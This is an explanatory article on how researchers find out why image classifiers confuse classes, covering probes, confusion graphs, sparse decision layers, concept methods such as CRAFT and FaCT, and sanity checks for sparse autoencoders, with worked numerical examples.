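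### True labels or the network's own answers?

Fröhlich and colleagues developed this approach into a method called GRAPHIC. They tested it on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and passes information between them. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the transformer was also trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

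GRAPHIC can train a probe on the true labels, on the network's predictions or on a mixture. The probe minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\text{CE}(z, y) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(z, \tilde{y})$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\tilde{y}$ is the network's prediction. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to a label. If the network labels a fox as a dog, λ = 1 trains the probe to answer "fox" and λ = 0 trains it to answer "dog". In both cases, the rows of the resulting matrix are the true classes.

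With λ = 1, the probe's accuracy measures how well a weighted sum can separate the classes at that layer. With λ = 0, the probe imitates the network, so its matrix is meant to show what the network has learned up to that layer. Fröhlich and her co-authors argue that such a probe can't be more accurate than the network, and at the last layer of their ResNet-50 the two accuracies did match. But a simple probe may be more accurate if the network's errors are scattered at random, because it may learn the main pattern without copying the errors.

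The two settings differed most at the start of training. After one pass through the training pictures, the ResNet-50 was right only 3% of the time and often answered "computer keyboard", "sea" or "possum". Probes with λ = 0 often gave the same answers. Probes with λ = 1 did not, and they were more accurate than the network, so the network's activations already separated the classes better than its decision layer did. When the researchers changed the order of the training pictures but kept the same starting weights, "road" and "bear" replaced "sea" and "possum" among the frequent answers. These early errors depended partly on which pictures came first, so they don't show that many classes looked like possums.

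Where in the network classes become distinguishable also depends on the type of network. In the ResNet-50, probes with λ = 1 became more accurate during training and then levelled off. In the transformer, the accuracy of probes on early layers rose and then fell. The same happened in smaller versions and on Tiny ImageNet.

### Finding groups of confused classes

A matrix with 100 classes has 9,900 off-diagonal cells, too many to read one by one. GRAPHIC therefore draws it as a directed graph. Each class is a point, and the thickness of the arrow from flatfish to man shows the share of flatfish labelled "man". The graph omits the diagonal.

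A program then looks for communities, groups of classes with more confusion among themselves than one would expect from how often each class is mislabelled and how often its label is given wrongly. It searches for the grouping with the highest modularity,

$$Q = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}} \left(A_{ij} - \frac{\text{out}_i\,\text{in}_j}{t}\right)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of class $i$ labelled as $j$, $\text{out}_i$ is the sum of the arrows leaving class $i$, $\text{in}_j$ is the sum of the arrows entering class $j$, and $t$ is the sum of all the arrows.

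Take an invented graph with five arrows:

| True class | Label given | Share of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Maple | oak | 30% |
| Oak | maple | 20% |
| Man | boy | 20% |
| Boy | man | 20% |
| Flatfish | man | 10% |

Modularity is 0.45 when maple and oak form one group, man and boy form another, and flatfish is alone. Moving flatfish into the group with man and boy raises it to 0.50, so the program chooses that grouping. It does this even though no person was labelled as a flatfish, so the direction of the arrows matters as well as the grouping.

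As the ResNet-50 trained, its communities came to resemble familiar categories such as trees, animals and people. The search for communities uses no class names, so these groups come from the errors alone. But a community of trees can arise from similar shapes, colours or backgrounds.

### Flatfish, maples and people

The researchers took activations at four stages of the ResNet-50. At the second stage of the trained network, probes often labelled flatfish as men but did not label men as flatfish. Flatfish belonged to the community of people at this stage but not at the last, where only weak confusion remained. Fröhlich and her co-authors therefore recommend checking several layers.

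They found the likely explanation by looking at the photographs, many of which show anglers holding up their catch. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions the same pattern in ImageNet, where most pictures of tench, another fish, include a fisherman. If few pictures of men include a flatfish, the anglers would also explain why the errors go one way, but so would a bias towards "man". One could test the angler explanation by removing the anglers from the pictures, or by comparing pictures of flatfish with and without an angler.

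The errors at the second stage are also the probe's errors, and the network may not make them. Suppose an early probe labels 15 of 100 flatfish pictures as "man", and the network's final output labels only two that way. At least 13 of the probe's 15 errors are then absent from the network's output. A developer could check this by listing the probe's and the network's answers for each picture.

The network confused maples and oaks in both directions, but more often labelled maples as oaks. Leaf colour was a possible reason, since many maples in the photographs had red or yellow autumn leaves while most oaks were green. The researchers then recoloured the leaves in five pictures of each kind of tree.

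| Pictures | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 autumn maples | to green | two became "oak", one became "willow" |
| 2 green maples | to autumn colours | one changed from "oak" to "maple"; one stayed "maple", and its probability rose from 14.6% to 15.7% |
| 5 oaks | leaf colour changed | two became "maple"; three stayed "oak" but with a higher probability of "maple" |

Six of the ten labels changed, and the other four pictures moved towards "maple", as expected. This is good evidence that leaf colour affects the answer, though the test was small and had no comparison edits, such as recolouring the sky. The test doesn't show how many of the network's maple errors come from colour. Fröhlich and her co-authors suggest adding pictures from all seasons. Doing so should make the network rely less on colour, but it might not reduce the confusion, because in pictures this small colour may be one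 of the few visible differences between the trees.

Man, woman, boy, girl and baby also formed a community, probably because some adults in the photographs were holding babies, some children were hard to identify as boys or girls, and there is no clear age at which a baby becomes a boy or a girl. The researchers asked 31 people aged 21 to 66 to label the validation pictures of these classes. They made fewer errors than the network but also confused boys, girls and babies. When the same picture came up again, they gave a different answer 17% of the time, although they reported at most two slips per 100 pictures. For one picture of a boy, 71% of them changed their answer.

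This supports the view that many of these pictures are ambiguous, but it doesn't explain every error in the community. The network confused women and girls in both directions, while people often labelled girls as women but much less often labelled women as girls. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that the network associates women with bikinis, which many women in the dataset wear, and so mistakes fully clothed women for girls. They also compared the network with people by class, not picture by picture.

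The graphs told the researchers where to look, and the explanations came from elsewhere.

| Confusion | What the graph showed | Source of the explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatfish as man | one-way errors, strongest in an early stage | looking at photographs | none |
| Maple and oak | errors both ways, more from maple to oak | looking at photographs | recolouring ten pictures |
| Man, woman, boy, girl, baby | one community | looking at photographs | relabelling by 31 people |
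| Convertible as sports car (Tiny ImageNet) | frequent errors | looking at photographs, since many "sports cars" are convertibles | none |

The last row is a problem of overlapping classes, like those that audits have found in ImageNet.

### Comparing activations without a probe

Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2026), in *ChannelExplorer*, describe a tool that compares the activations themselves. It works with channels, each of which is a grid showing how strongly one feature responds across the picture. The tool reduces every channel to one number per picture and offers three views of each layer:

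- A scatterplot places pictures with similar activations close together.
- A similarity table compares the most active channels of two pictures. It divides the number of channels they have in common by the number that appear in either list. If each picture has ten such channels and they share six, the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43.
- A heatmap shows which channels respond to most pictures of one class and few of the others.

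A scatterplot of a late layer of Inception-v3 split the ImageNet class "ox" into two clusters, one mostly of muskoxen and the other of bulls. It also separated out a few pictures that were labelled "tiger cat" but showed tigers. A confusion matrix would not have shown either division.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues dispute the idea that early layers classify pictures into groups. In their view, these layers in modern networks extract simple features for later layers to use. The disagreement is partly about words, because a probe can separate animals from vehicles using a layer that only detects textures and edges, if fur textures are common in animals and straight edges are common in vehicles.

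Nine graduate students tried the tool on 25 pictures from five classes. All agreed that white sharks and tiger sharks were the most confused pair, and they chose a similar range of layers where separation changed unexpectedly. They thought retraining those layers might help, but the study didn't test this. The tool shows which channels respond to which classes but not how those channels affect later layers, which the researchers had to measure by removing channels. Removing up to 74% of the channels in one late layer of Inception-v3 hardly changed accuracy, so a network can do without many channels that respond to its pictures.

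### Does the network use what a probe can read?

A probe shows that a layer's activations contain enough information to separate two classes, but later layers may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing.

Huang and Chang (2025) tested this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer trained to count black shapes in simple pictures. The network has a set of activations for each patch of the picture and another set, the summary, from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the number of shapes from each set. Then, while the network processed a picture with one shape, they replaced activations with those from the same place in the network for a picture with two, and checked whether its answer changed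 from 1 to 2.

| Activations | Could a probe read the count? | Did copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape, middle layers | poorly | yes |
| Patch with a shape, final layers | yes, over 90% accuracy | no |
| Summary, middle layers | yes, over 90% accuracy | no |
| Summary, final layers | yes | yes |

A researcher with only the probes would have looked in the wrong places for the cause of an answer. Copying in the other direction, from one shape to two, gave the same pattern, and so did tests on 20 pairs of pictures. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still moving information from the patches to the summary, so later layers may overwrite whatever the researchers copy into the summary there. These results come from one network on an artificial task, but they show that neither a high nor a low probe score establishes whether the network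 uses the information being probed.

Networks that classify objects show a similar gap. Kirichenko's team made pictures with a coat or a dress in the lower half and a digit, 0 or 1, in the upper half. The garment was the correct class, but in the training pictures each garment always appeared with the same digit. When the pairing was broken, the network's accuracy on the worst-affected group was 0%. Yet a probe on its last convolutional layer distinguished coats from dresses with high accuracy. The probe's confusion matrix would show two well-separated classes, even though the network's output confuses them when the pairing is broken.

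In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The table shows how often two ImageNet networks' predictions matched the shape or the texture, and how often probes correctly identified each from the networks' late convolutional layers.

| | AlexNet, shape | AlexNet, texture | ResNet-50, shape | ResNet-50, texture |
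|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | 19% | 32% | 16% | 41% |
| Probe's accuracy | 78% | 66% | 66% | 81% |

The probes were trained on these unusual pictures and the networks were not, so the probes' higher scores are unsurprising. Their relative accuracy on shape and texture is more informative. In AlexNet, the probes identified shape more accurately than texture, even though the network itself more often classified by texture.

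Some of what a probe reads may not come from training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) decoded the colour of objects perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Training on another feature, such as shape, made colour harder to decode but didn't remove it. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful check. If the probe separates maples from oaks equally well there, its success on the trained network is little evidence of what the network has learned.

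A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a layer can contain information that no weighted sum of its activations can recover. Later layers can combine activations in more complicated ways, so two classes that a probe confuses at the second stage may already be distinguishable there.

### Does it help to imitate the network?

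Setting λ to 0 partly answers the objection. In the pictures of garments and digits, a probe trained on the true labels can learn to identify the garment, which the network doesn't use. A probe trained on the network's outputs has to match them even when the digit and the garment indicate different classes, so it would learn to rely on the digit. Its confusion matrix would then show the network's errors.

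This works only if the probe's training pictures include some where the digit and the garment don't match. If they always match, as they did when the network was trained, both predict the network's answers equally well and the probe could use either. GRAPHIC trains its probes on pictures from the network's training set, where a misleading cue is likely to match the label most of the time.

The value of λ also makes no difference when the network is always right. Huang and Chang's network had reached 100% accuracy, so its predictions matched the true labels. Probes with λ = 0 and λ = 1 would have been identical, and both would have read the count from activations that had no effect on the answer.

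Even a probe that matches all of a network's answers may use different features to reach them. A probe at the second stage of the ResNet-50 might label a flatfish "man" because of the colour of the angler's hands, while later layers recognise people by their faces. Similarly, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features in language models most closely aligned with a probe did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour. They conclude that finding the features a model uses requires an intervention.

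A linear probe matches the decision layer most reliably when it reads the layer just before it, where an exact copy is possible. But a developer doesn't need a probe there, because the decision layer's weights are available.

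## Which internal features do confused classes share?

The weights of the decision layer should show which features two confused classes share. But in a standard ResNet-50, few of the 2,048 weights for each class are exactly zero, so nearly every pair of classes shares nearly every feature.

### Giving each class fewer features

Wong and colleagues got round this by training a new decision layer on top of an existing network. They left the feature extractor unchanged and added a penalty on the weights $\beta_j$ to the usual training loss:

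$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2 + \alpha\sum_j |\beta_j|\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and $\alpha$ sets the balance between its two parts. The second part pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy. The table compares the two layers on the same standard network.

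| ImageNet accuracy | Original layer | Refitted layer |
|---|---|---|
| With all features | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| With only the ten highest-weighted features | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Without those ten | 55.2% | 10.8% |

Ten features account for almost everything the refitted layer does. The original layer still classifies images correctly more than half the time without its top ten features, so a short list of its most important features would not describe well how it works.

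The refitted layer was also easier for people to interpret. Annotators saw pictures of five features that the network used for a hidden class, then chose which of three photographs best matched them. They chose the photograph that the network scored highest for that class 63% of the time with the refitted layer, compared with 36% with the original layer and 33% expected from guessing.

An explanation taken from the new layer describes the refitted network. The original network may classify the same picture correctly, or may make the same error through hundreds of small weights. Some findings do carry over to the original. When Wong and colleagues pasted a chain-link fence into photographs, the refitted network labelled them "ballplayer", but the original network changed its answer in only some cases. In a toxic-comment classifier, adding "christianity" to a toxic comment made the refitted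 version classify it as harmless 74% of the time and the original version 62%. A developer can use the refitted layer to find features that may cause errors, but has to check them on the network in use.

### Which feature tipped the picture?

For a picture $x$ with true class $l$ and wrong prediction $p$, Wong and colleagues score each feature by

$$\gamma_i = (W_{p,i} - W_{l,i})\, f_i(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. A positive score means that the feature favoured the wrong class. For the fox on the lawn, which the invented network labelled as a dog, the scores are:

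| Feature | Activation | Dog weight minus fox weight | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed muzzle | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Reddish fur | 1.0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Lawn | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The scores add up to −0.1, and adding the 0.2 difference in bias gives dog a lead of 0.1. Setting the lawn feature to zero lowers dog's score to 3.0 and fox's to 4.3, which corrects the error.

Wong and colleagues report that setting a single feature to zero corrects over 30% of the refitted layer's errors on ImageNet. In the detailed study in their appendix, the share was 26%, or 5,673 images. That study used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, because such networks have features that are easier to visualize. Its refitted layer had an accuracy of 57.65% and used about 39 features per class.

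These shares depend on how close the two classes' scores were. Removing a feature reduces the wrong class's lead by γ, so it corrects the error whenever γ is larger than the lead and no third class overtakes. Suppose the biases are equal and three features have γ values of 0.9, 0.8 and −1.2. The wrong class leads by 0.5, and removing either of the first two features corrects the error, so neither is the only cause. If the values are 0.7, 0.7 and −0.4, the lead is 1.0 and removing any one feature does not correct the error, although the first two together produced it. The remaining 74% of errors may therefore also come from identifiable features, but not from one alone.

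Wong and colleagues tested whether people can see what the blamed feature responded to. They took 1,330 of the 5,673 pictures and showed each to five annotators without revealing the true or predicted class. Beside each picture were two computer-generated images, each showing a pattern that strongly activates one feature. One image was for the feature that most favoured the true class, and the other was for either the blamed feature or one picked at random.

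| Second feature | Annotators saw it in the photograph | Annotators chose it as the better match |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed feature | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

So in most of these pictures the blamed feature responded to something that people can also see. But the comparison with random features is an easy one, because a random feature is often barely active in the picture, while the blamed one must be active to have a high score. People might match any strongly active feature to the photograph, whether or not it contributed to the error. A harder comparison would use a feature that is just as active but has a γ near zero.

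### Counting shared features

When each class has only a few dozen features, researchers can count how many two classes share. Wong and colleagues found that this number correlates with how often the refitted network confuses the two classes. They measured confusion by the larger of the two error rates for each pair. Their example is "pier" and "suspension bridge", which the network confuses 16% of the time in one direction and 24% in the other. They show five of the features it uses for both.

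This count and γ correspond to the two meanings of "shared feature" described earlier. A feature with equal weights for pier and suspension bridge counts as shared, but its γ is always zero, so only γ can show which features led the classifier to choose one class over the other for a particular picture.

Confused classes may also share features because some training images are mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues found a suspension bridge labelled "pier" in ImageNet. If the training set contains similar mistakes, a decision layer trained on it will learn to treat bridge cables as evidence for "pier". The refitted layer alone couldn't show that the labels were the cause.

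Two classes can share a feature without being confused. Wong and colleagues showed annotators 1,000 pairs of classes that share a feature, with three photographs from each class that strongly activate it. The annotators said whether they saw a common pattern and whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They most often named colours and shapes. One pair was marimbas and ice lollies, which a network can probably tell apart easily.

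### Similarity without any pictures

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, keep the original decision layer and compare all of its weights at once. They treat the list of weights for a class as a template of that class, and measure how alike two templates are by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_a, w_b) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_b}{\|w_a\|\,\|w_b\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two classes' weights is 1 if the classes give the features the same relative weights and 0 if they have no features in common. Calculating it requires no test pictures. In the invented network, the weights are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 for dog and 1.2, 1.6 and 0.5 for fox, so the similarity is 2.75/(1.87 × 2.06), or 0.71.

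To compare these similarities with the errors, Filus and colleagues turn both into graphs. They sort the classes into groups and link the classes within each group by a tree made of the strongest similarities. They do the same with the confusion matrix, after averaging the two directions of confusion for each pair of classes. They count the share of links in the error graph that also appear in the similarity graph as the share of confusions that perceived similarity explains.

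Among eight networks trained on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, this share was higher for those with greater "semantic depth", meaning that the linked classes are closer relatives in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific. The trend needs checking because the published depth scores for a ResNet-152 and a vision transformer are identical for all five ways of grouping the classes, which is unlikely for two such different networks.

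"Explains" is also a strong word for this kind of match. Averaging the two directions of confusion hides cases where one class is mistaken for another but not the reverse, and cosine similarity can't capture these cases because it is the same in both directions. The weights don't show how often a feature is active. The dog and fox classes might have similar weights for a lawn feature, for example, but that matters only in pictures with lawns.

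Two classes can have similar weights because they look alike or because they appear in similar settings. Like the confusion matrix, the weights alone don't show which reason applies. One network had similar templates for "coral reef" and "rock beauty", a reef fish. Filus and colleagues looked at the training pictures of each class that matched the other's template best and worst. The worst matches were a reef photographed from a distance and a fish out of water, which suggests that the network links the two because they often appear together. The same network linked coral reefs with boletes, a kind of mushroom, probably because both grow in clusters and so look alike. Another network linked robins with stages. Filus and colleagues suggest that both may have sky behind them and that some musical instruments look like branches, but they didn't test this.

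### A separate list of concepts for each class

So far a "feature" has meant the value of one unit in the network's last layer of activations. But a unit in a vision network typically responds to several concepts, and one concept is usually spread over several units (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*). If the same unit responds to fur and to carpet, a high weight for it in two classes is hard to interpret.

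Many researchers therefore look for combinations of units that are easier to interpret. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, collect the pictures that a network assigns to one class, cut patches out of them and record the activations for each patch. They then break the table of activations $A$ into two smaller tables with no negative numbers:

$$A \approx UV$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of activations that recurs across patches. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one patch. To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT varies the amounts and records how much the class score changes. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can take the patches where it is strongest and repeat the process in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into simpler parts.

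Fel and colleagues select images by the network's predicted class rather than the true label, so that misclassified images are included. In their opening example, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows which region influenced the prediction, but not which features the network detected there. Their method, CRAFT, identified two concepts, which they call "dirt" and "ski pants". They point out that people often wear ski pants to shovel snow, and that the network had probably not been trained on images of astronauts' trousers.

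The explanation is plausible, but it depends partly on the name. CRAFT produces a group of similar patches, which people then name. "Ski pants" suggests that the network learned about the clothes of people who shovel snow, but the same patches might also be described as "pale, creased fabric", which would suggest only that two materials look alike. More pictures, such as ones of ski pants in bright colours, could help to decide between the names.

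CRAFT is awkward for studying confusions because it builds a new list of concepts for each class. The lists for basketball and volleyball may both contain a wooden floor, but CRAFT doesn't link the two entries or show whether they are the same pattern. When Visser and colleagues compared beagles with foxhounds, they avoided this problem by taking concepts only from the beagles and measuring their effect on the scores for both classes. But their list would have been different if they had started from the foxhounds.

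### One dictionary for all classes

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, use one list for every class. They build it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In symbols,

$$x \approx uV$$

where $x$ is the list of activations at one position in the picture, $V$ is the dictionary and $u$ gives the amount of each entry. This resembles the formula for CRAFT, but the dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 entries and usually at most 32 of them can be active at one position. A wheel entry, for instance, can serve for school buses and bicycles alike.

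Researchers usually attach a sparse autoencoder to a trained network only to measure its activations. FaCT makes the autoencoder part of the network. The later layers receive only the activations as the autoencoder rewrites them, so anything its dictionary leaves out can't affect the prediction. As with the refitted decision layer, the explanation therefore applies to the altered network. The change lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points.

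FaCT also needs a special type of network called B-cos, whose layers have no biases. Each unit computes

$$f(x) = (\hat{w}\cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat{w}, x)|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a list of weights scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a fixed number. For any given picture, the cosine is just a number, so each unit is a weighted sum of its inputs. A chain of such sums is again a weighted sum, and every class score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per concept:

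$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k \text{contribution}_{k,c}$$

This works for a dictionary in any layer, whereas the simple sum of weights and activations works only for the last layer. The same calculation can trace a concept back to pixels or to concepts in an earlier layer. In one image, an early "curve" concept accounted for 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

We can't use an exact sum to work out what would happen without a concept, because the weights in the sum depend on the picture. For example, a single unit with $B = 2$, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs of 3 and 4 has a cosine of 1, so the inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to an output of 5. Removing the second input lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 rather than the 3.2 that input contributed.

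Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. Scores and accuracy fell faster with their ranking than with two older ones, including the one CRAFT uses. Part of the steep drop in earlier layers came from a few concepts that are active in every picture. The researchers suspect that these represent the average activations, which the dictionary needs for every picture. When they kept these concepts, the steep drop disappeared, but their ranking still did better than the others. Such concepts are best left out of a list of what two classes share, because they appear in every pair and act much like a bias term.

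### The basketball picture

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used FaCT to examine a picture of basketball that the network labelled "volleyball". They split the basketball and volleyball scores into contributions from a dictionary of concepts in the network's last block, and selected six concepts from the top twelve for each score.

| Concept | Researchers' description | Word from a naming program | Contributes to |
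|---|---|---|---|
| A | ball | balls | both |
| B | jerseys | jerseys | both |
| C | person in a sports shirt | rugby | both |
| D | limbs | flexible | both |
| E | volleyball | volleyball | volleyball only |
| F | basketball | basketball | basketball only |

The naming program compares when each concept is active across a set of pictures with how strongly a network trained on pictures and text associates those pictures with common English words. The researchers then chose the best of its top three suggestions, but "rugby" and "flexible" still suggest something different from a shirt and a pair of arms. A developer who read "rugby" might look for rugby pictures in the training set, which they might not do if the name were "person in a sports shirt".

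Concepts A to D explain why the network gave both sports high scores, but they don't yet explain why volleyball scored higher. For that, we need each concept's contribution to volleyball minus its contribution to basketball, as in γ. We can't simply subtract the published figures, because each is a percentage of all the positive contributions to its own class's score. Suppose the positive contributions add up to 20 for volleyball and 16 for basketball. A ball concept that supplies 10% of each adds 2.0 to volleyball and 1.6 to basketball, so it raises volleyball's score by 0.4 more even though the percentages are equal.

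Concept E clearly favoured volleyball, but the useful question is what activated it, because saying that the network found "volleyball" in the picture almost restates the error. FaCT can help by tracing the concept to pixels, which might show the ball, a raised arm or the lines on the floor.

The researchers ran CRAFT on the same picture and got two separate lists, with what looks like the same floor in both. This illustrates the advantage of a common dictionary, but the comparison covers only one picture. The researchers also used CRAFT on a ResNet-50 and FaCT on a DenseNet-121, and the two networks may not have used the same evidence. To analyse a whole cell, they would need to add up the contributions over all basketball pictures labelled "volleyball" and compare them with those for correctly labelled basketball pictures.

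### Do more distinct concepts mean fewer confusions?

If shared concepts lead to confusion, a network with more distinct concepts should confuse fewer classes. Amjad and colleagues measure the distinctiveness of two concepts as one minus the cosine similarity of their directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ in the network's activations:

$$D = 1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

The concepts were found with CRAFT. The good versions of the two networks had more distinct concepts for "person" than the poor versions, and less confusion.

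But these snapshots came from different points in training, and their accuracies differed widely. The ResNet-50 versions scored 83% and 58%, and the VGG-16 versions scored 84% and 53%. It is fairer to compare the two more accurate versions with each other. Of those, the ResNet-50 had slightly more distinct concepts and slightly less confusion, and the same was true of the two less accurate versions. But both pairs would fit this pattern by chance one time in four. It would take many networks of similar accuracy to show that distinctiveness matters by itself.

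Amjad and colleagues also report a "concept error", the share of concepts that don't belong to the labelled object. It rose from 0.20 to 0.38 in the ResNet-50. To calculate it, they decided for themselves which concepts belonged to a person and which to the surroundings, and they recommend a proper study with human judges.

Their individual examples are more informative about causes than the averages. In the good VGG-16, the concepts for "tennis racket" mostly showed people. They also trained a ResNet-50 to 96% accuracy on pictures for driverless trains. Its concepts for "person" relied heavily on platforms and staircases, where the people in the dataset usually stood, and "person" was least distinct from "track". The network might therefore misclassify a person on the rails, a risk that the high accuracy doesn't show.

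A single direction per concept can also hide where the confusion lies. Mikriukov and colleagues compute a separate direction for every picture and look at how they are spread out. In one object detector, the directions for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. They also found that networks can split a class such as "car" into near and distant cars.

An average can mislead. Suppose near cars have the direction (1, 0), while distant cars and all trucks have the direction (0, 1). The average for cars is (0.5, 0.5), and its distinctiveness from trucks is 0.29, but near cars have a distinctiveness of 1 and distant cars have 0. A developer who saw only the 0.29 would think that cars in general somewhat resemble trucks, when only distant cars do.

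### A confusion matrix for one feature

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool that draws a separate confusion matrix for each dictionary feature, using only the items that activate it. They built it for text, and in their example a classifier sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science, with a dictionary of 6,144 features. A user can pick a cell, such as science articles labelled "business", and rank the features by the share of their items that falls in that cell.

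The method would work the same way for images, but the ranking needs care. In this hypothetical example, a developer wants to know which features are associated with the classifier labelling foxes as dogs.

| | Reddish fur | Lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes that activate the feature | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, labelled as dogs | 10 | 20 |
| Dogs that activate the feature | 0 | 150 |
| Share of all its pictures in the cell | 10/50 = 20% | 20/200 = 10% |
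| Share of its foxes in the cell | 10/50 = 20% | 20/50 = 40% |

Reddish fur tops the SAEfarer ranking because it is active only in foxes, although foxes on lawns are twice as likely to be labelled as dogs. Dividing by the number of foxes instead of the number of pictures avoids this. Fur also has a higher weight for fox than for dog in the invented network, so it counted against the error in every picture where it was active. A matrix for one feature shows where the feature is active, but the weights or contributions are needed to tell which class it favoured.

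Kerrigan and colleagues likewise caution that their rankings show a correlation between a feature and an error, not that the feature caused it. The rankings also treat weak and strong activations alike, although weak ones are often less clear. One feature was most active for the Space Shuttle but also responded weakly to the verb "shuttled" and to the USS Enterprise, so a matrix that includes all these articles is not specific to spacecraft.

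Five doctoral students tried the tool and generally found the rankings helpful. For some features with high error rates, they thought the network's confusion was reasonable, but the short extracts on screen didn't show whether the network or the label was wrong. Several also doubted the quality of the dictionary, because some features had no clear meaning.

### Would a random dictionary look as good?

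Their doubt applies to sparse autoencoders in general. A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without containing the features the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

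FaCT uses the TopK type of autoencoder, which is somewhat reassuring, but the autoencoders recovered almost only common features. A small cell of the confusion matrix may depend on something that appears in only a few pictures, such as a particular kind of net behind a basketball player, and a dictionary could easily lack an entry for it.

Nobody has a list of true features for a real network, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues used activations from language models to check whether partly random dictionaries would pass these tests too. In one version, each dictionary entry had to stay close to a random starting direction throughout training. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

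| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately it rewrites the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a short description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features identify a topic | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely edits to features change the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A feature that is easy to describe, or even one that changes the output as expected, may come from a dictionary whose entries barely changed from their initial values during training.

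Training could still change the partly random entries, however. Each entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which let it turn by up to 37 degrees. A turn that large can bring an entry to a similarity of 0.6 with any other direction, whereas two random directions in the main model the researchers tested typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers kept the entries completely fixed, the first score fell to 0.58 and the last to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict" against the method.

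Another test trains the dictionary as usual, but on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and found features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. The later *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar scores in many settings, but not all. One possible reason is that the input already has structure. An untrained image network can preserve information about colour, as the probes on the untrained AlexNet showed, so a dictionary trained on it might well contain a clear "red" feature.

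It also matters whether a second training run would produce the same dictionary. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares dictionaries trained from different random starts. With limited computing power, their entries were hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries, even when the autoencoders seemed to have finished learning. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found more agreement between their dictionaries, which scored 0.76 in an earlier layer and 0.70 in a late one, where 1 is a perfect match. They varied the number of active entries and didn't report what random dictionaries would score.

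FaCT's exact sums don't show that its concepts reflect something the network learned. If we replaced its dictionary with random directions, the predictions would probably get worse, but the contributions would still add up to each score. For the basketball picture, one could train a second dictionary from a new random start, build a third with random entries, and repeat the analysis with both. If a jersey concept contributed to both sports in the two trained dictionaries but not in the random one, it would be more likely to reflect something the network had learned.

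## How can one test whether a feature causes a confusion?

A feature can appear in every picture in a cell and cause none of the errors. Suppose a network labels 20 foxes as dogs, and all 20 stand on a lawn in front of a wooden fence. The lawn raises the score for "dog", while the fence raises every class's score by the same amount. If neither appears with the correctly labelled foxes, counting how often each feature appears can't show which one causes the errors, but editing the pictures can. The network still labels the foxes as dogs when someone paints out the fence, but labels them correctly when someone paints out the lawn.

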